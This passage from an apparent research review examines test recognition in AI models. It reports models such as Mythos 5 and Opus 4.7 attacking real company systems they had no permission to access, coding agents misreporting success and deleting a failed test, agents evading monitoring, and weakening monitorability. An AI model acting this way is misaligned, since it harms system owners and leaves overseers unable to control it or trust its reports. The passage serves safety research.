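Claude Opus 4.7 did something similar for another reason. It recognised that it had reached a real company, but assumed that the company was part of the exercise because it had the same name as the fictional target. Anthropic separated the two beliefs with different edits:

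| What the researchers added | Runs in which Opus 4.7 acted against the company's system |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% |
| A registration record showing a long-established business | 67% |
| A banner on the system saying that access is not permitted | 23% |
| A note from the operator forbidding access | 0% |

Like earlier experiments with walls and doors, this one distinguishes between possible explanations of a model's behaviour. The model's behaviour depended on whether it thought it had permission, and hardly at all on whether it thought the target was real. Without the edits, an observer might have given the same explanation for both models' behaviour.

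Anthropic found no sign that the models wanted anything beyond completing the task they had been given. It describes the faults as recklessness and biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it continue. But we can't tell from the conduct alone how much was bad reasoning and how much was indifference to harm, which is the same problem Armstrong and Mindermann raised. Anthropic originally said the models attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. It now thinks it relied too heavily on what the models said they believed.

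### More realistic tests

The obvious response to test recognition is to build tests that a model can't tell from real use, which lowers $q_T$ towards $q_U$. Anthropic tried to recreate the incidents in simulation, with an automated auditor playing the outside world and an exercise that could not be solved within the permitted scope. In 150 runs, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action 82% of the time, compared with 31% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 33% for the newer Mythos 5.1.

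This reproduced the behaviour and ranked the newer models as safer. However, in every harmful run the model had correctly said that something about the situation was fake. In 24% of Mythos 5's harmful runs, it accepted that the computers were real but thought the people it met were bots or actors. The newer models may have noticed flaws in the simulation, such as messages from "people" that were written by a language model and read that way. Anthropic therefore can't tell how much of the remaining 31% or 33% would occur in a real system. The auditor also tries to provoke bad behaviour, so the rates are probably higher than a fixed environment would produce.

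UK AISI likewise names test recognition as an important limitation of its work on sabotage by AI models. Anthropic suspects that its models, when unsure, lean towards concluding that they are in a simulation because so many of their training environments are simulations. Making those environments more realistic could strengthen this tendency, because a model would have more reason to suspect that real use is also a simulation.

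### Evidence from real use

Researchers who study real sessions don't need to simulate them. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) searched 8,600 real coding-agent sessions and found that agents severely misrepresented their success in about 2% of them and severely evaded monitoring in about another 2%. In one session, the agent deleted a test it had failed to convert, then said it had converted the tests.

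We can measure these rates without assuming that behaviour in a test carries over. However, the search has to recognise misconduct, and the rates are available only after the agent has acted. Rare behaviour can also be missed. If a perfect search of 8,600 randomly chosen sessions found no case of some behaviour, its true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 2,900, at 95% confidence. An agent that runs millions of sessions could then show that behaviour hundreds of times per million.

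Real use also contains few environments that distinguish a proxy goal from the intended one, because most users ask for ordinary things that an agent with either goal would do in the same way. Hsu and Arnesen learn more from both tests and real use by matching decisions in one with similar decisions in the other. Their approach can show that a particular test is misleading, as it did in their study, but only for situations that users have already created.

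### Changing what models believe

Some researchers would rather influence what models know or assume about tests. *Models probably should not know so much about how we train* (Cam, 2026) proposes removing information about specific training environments, evaluations and oversight methods from the text that models first learn from. *Plan B for Alignment* (Brazilek and Ornament, 2026) proposes making real use resemble a test, instead of making tests more realistic. This is meant for a model that behaves well by default and acts on hidden aims only when it is sure it isn't being tested. For such a model, raising $q_U$ matters more than lowering $q_T$.

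Neither proposal comes with experimental results. Cam says the argument relies heavily on intuition and that experiments are under way. The case of Mythos 5 also counts against making real use look like a test, because the model did harm in the real world while insisting it was in a simulation. This proposal would help with a model that behaves better when it suspects a test, but could hurt with one that behaves worse.

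There is better evidence that changing a model's beliefs can change its behaviour. Højmark and colleagues showed this by training models on invented documents about graders. Anthropic showed it within a single run of another model from the incidents, an unreleased research model, by writing the opening of the model's next piece of reasoning. The model backed off within ten turns in every run when Anthropic wrote that the situation was real, but never when Anthropic wrote that it was a simulation. This shows how the model acts on a belief it can't ignore, and it may act differently on one it has to reach by itself.

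A third option is to leave the model's beliefs alone and train it to behave the same whatever it believes, so that $b_T$ equals $b_R$. Anthropic asks for this in its written principles for Claude. The company also has training environments in which a task is impossible for a legitimate reason and the model is rewarded only for accepting failure. It left early versions of these out of the final training of Mythos 5, partly because it feared they made the model lazy, and now considers that a mistake. In simulated scenarios, a version of Mythos 5 trained with more of these environments averaged 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, against 4.1 for the released model. These results don't establish whether the improvement holds outside tests, which the training was meant to ensure.

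### Reading the activations

If a model's statements about its situation are unreliable, its internal activations might show how it interprets that situation. Anthropic used two tools on the Mythos 5 transcript. One translates activations into paragraphs of ordinary language, and the other measures how closely an activation resembles those that usually precede a given word.

The model explicitly called its environment simulated in 234 actions. In 44 of these (19%), the first tool's description indicated that the environment was real, although the surrounding text expressed no doubt that it was simulated. The second tool found signs of words such as "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6% of positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2% in similar control sentences.

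Anthropic calls this weak evidence that the model's statements did not fully match its internal state. The first tool can produce false descriptions, and the second gives only a score for a single word. Some readings may also reflect only the text the model was writing. In 4% of the answers in which Mythos 5 called its actions harmless, the first tool repeatedly described the model as rationalising, for instance by building a justification for continuing, but the model was writing an argument for continuing at the time.

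Activations can help most when they disagree with what a model says, but that is also when researchers have the least to check them against. Researchers have more experience with a model's written reasoning and its answers to questions than with activation readings, so Anthropic still trusts those more. But written reasoning is becoming less dependable. UK AISI found that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and can better control what their reasoning shows when asked to. In the accompanying technical paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than they had expected. UK AISI does not think any other method can yet fully replace visible reasoning.
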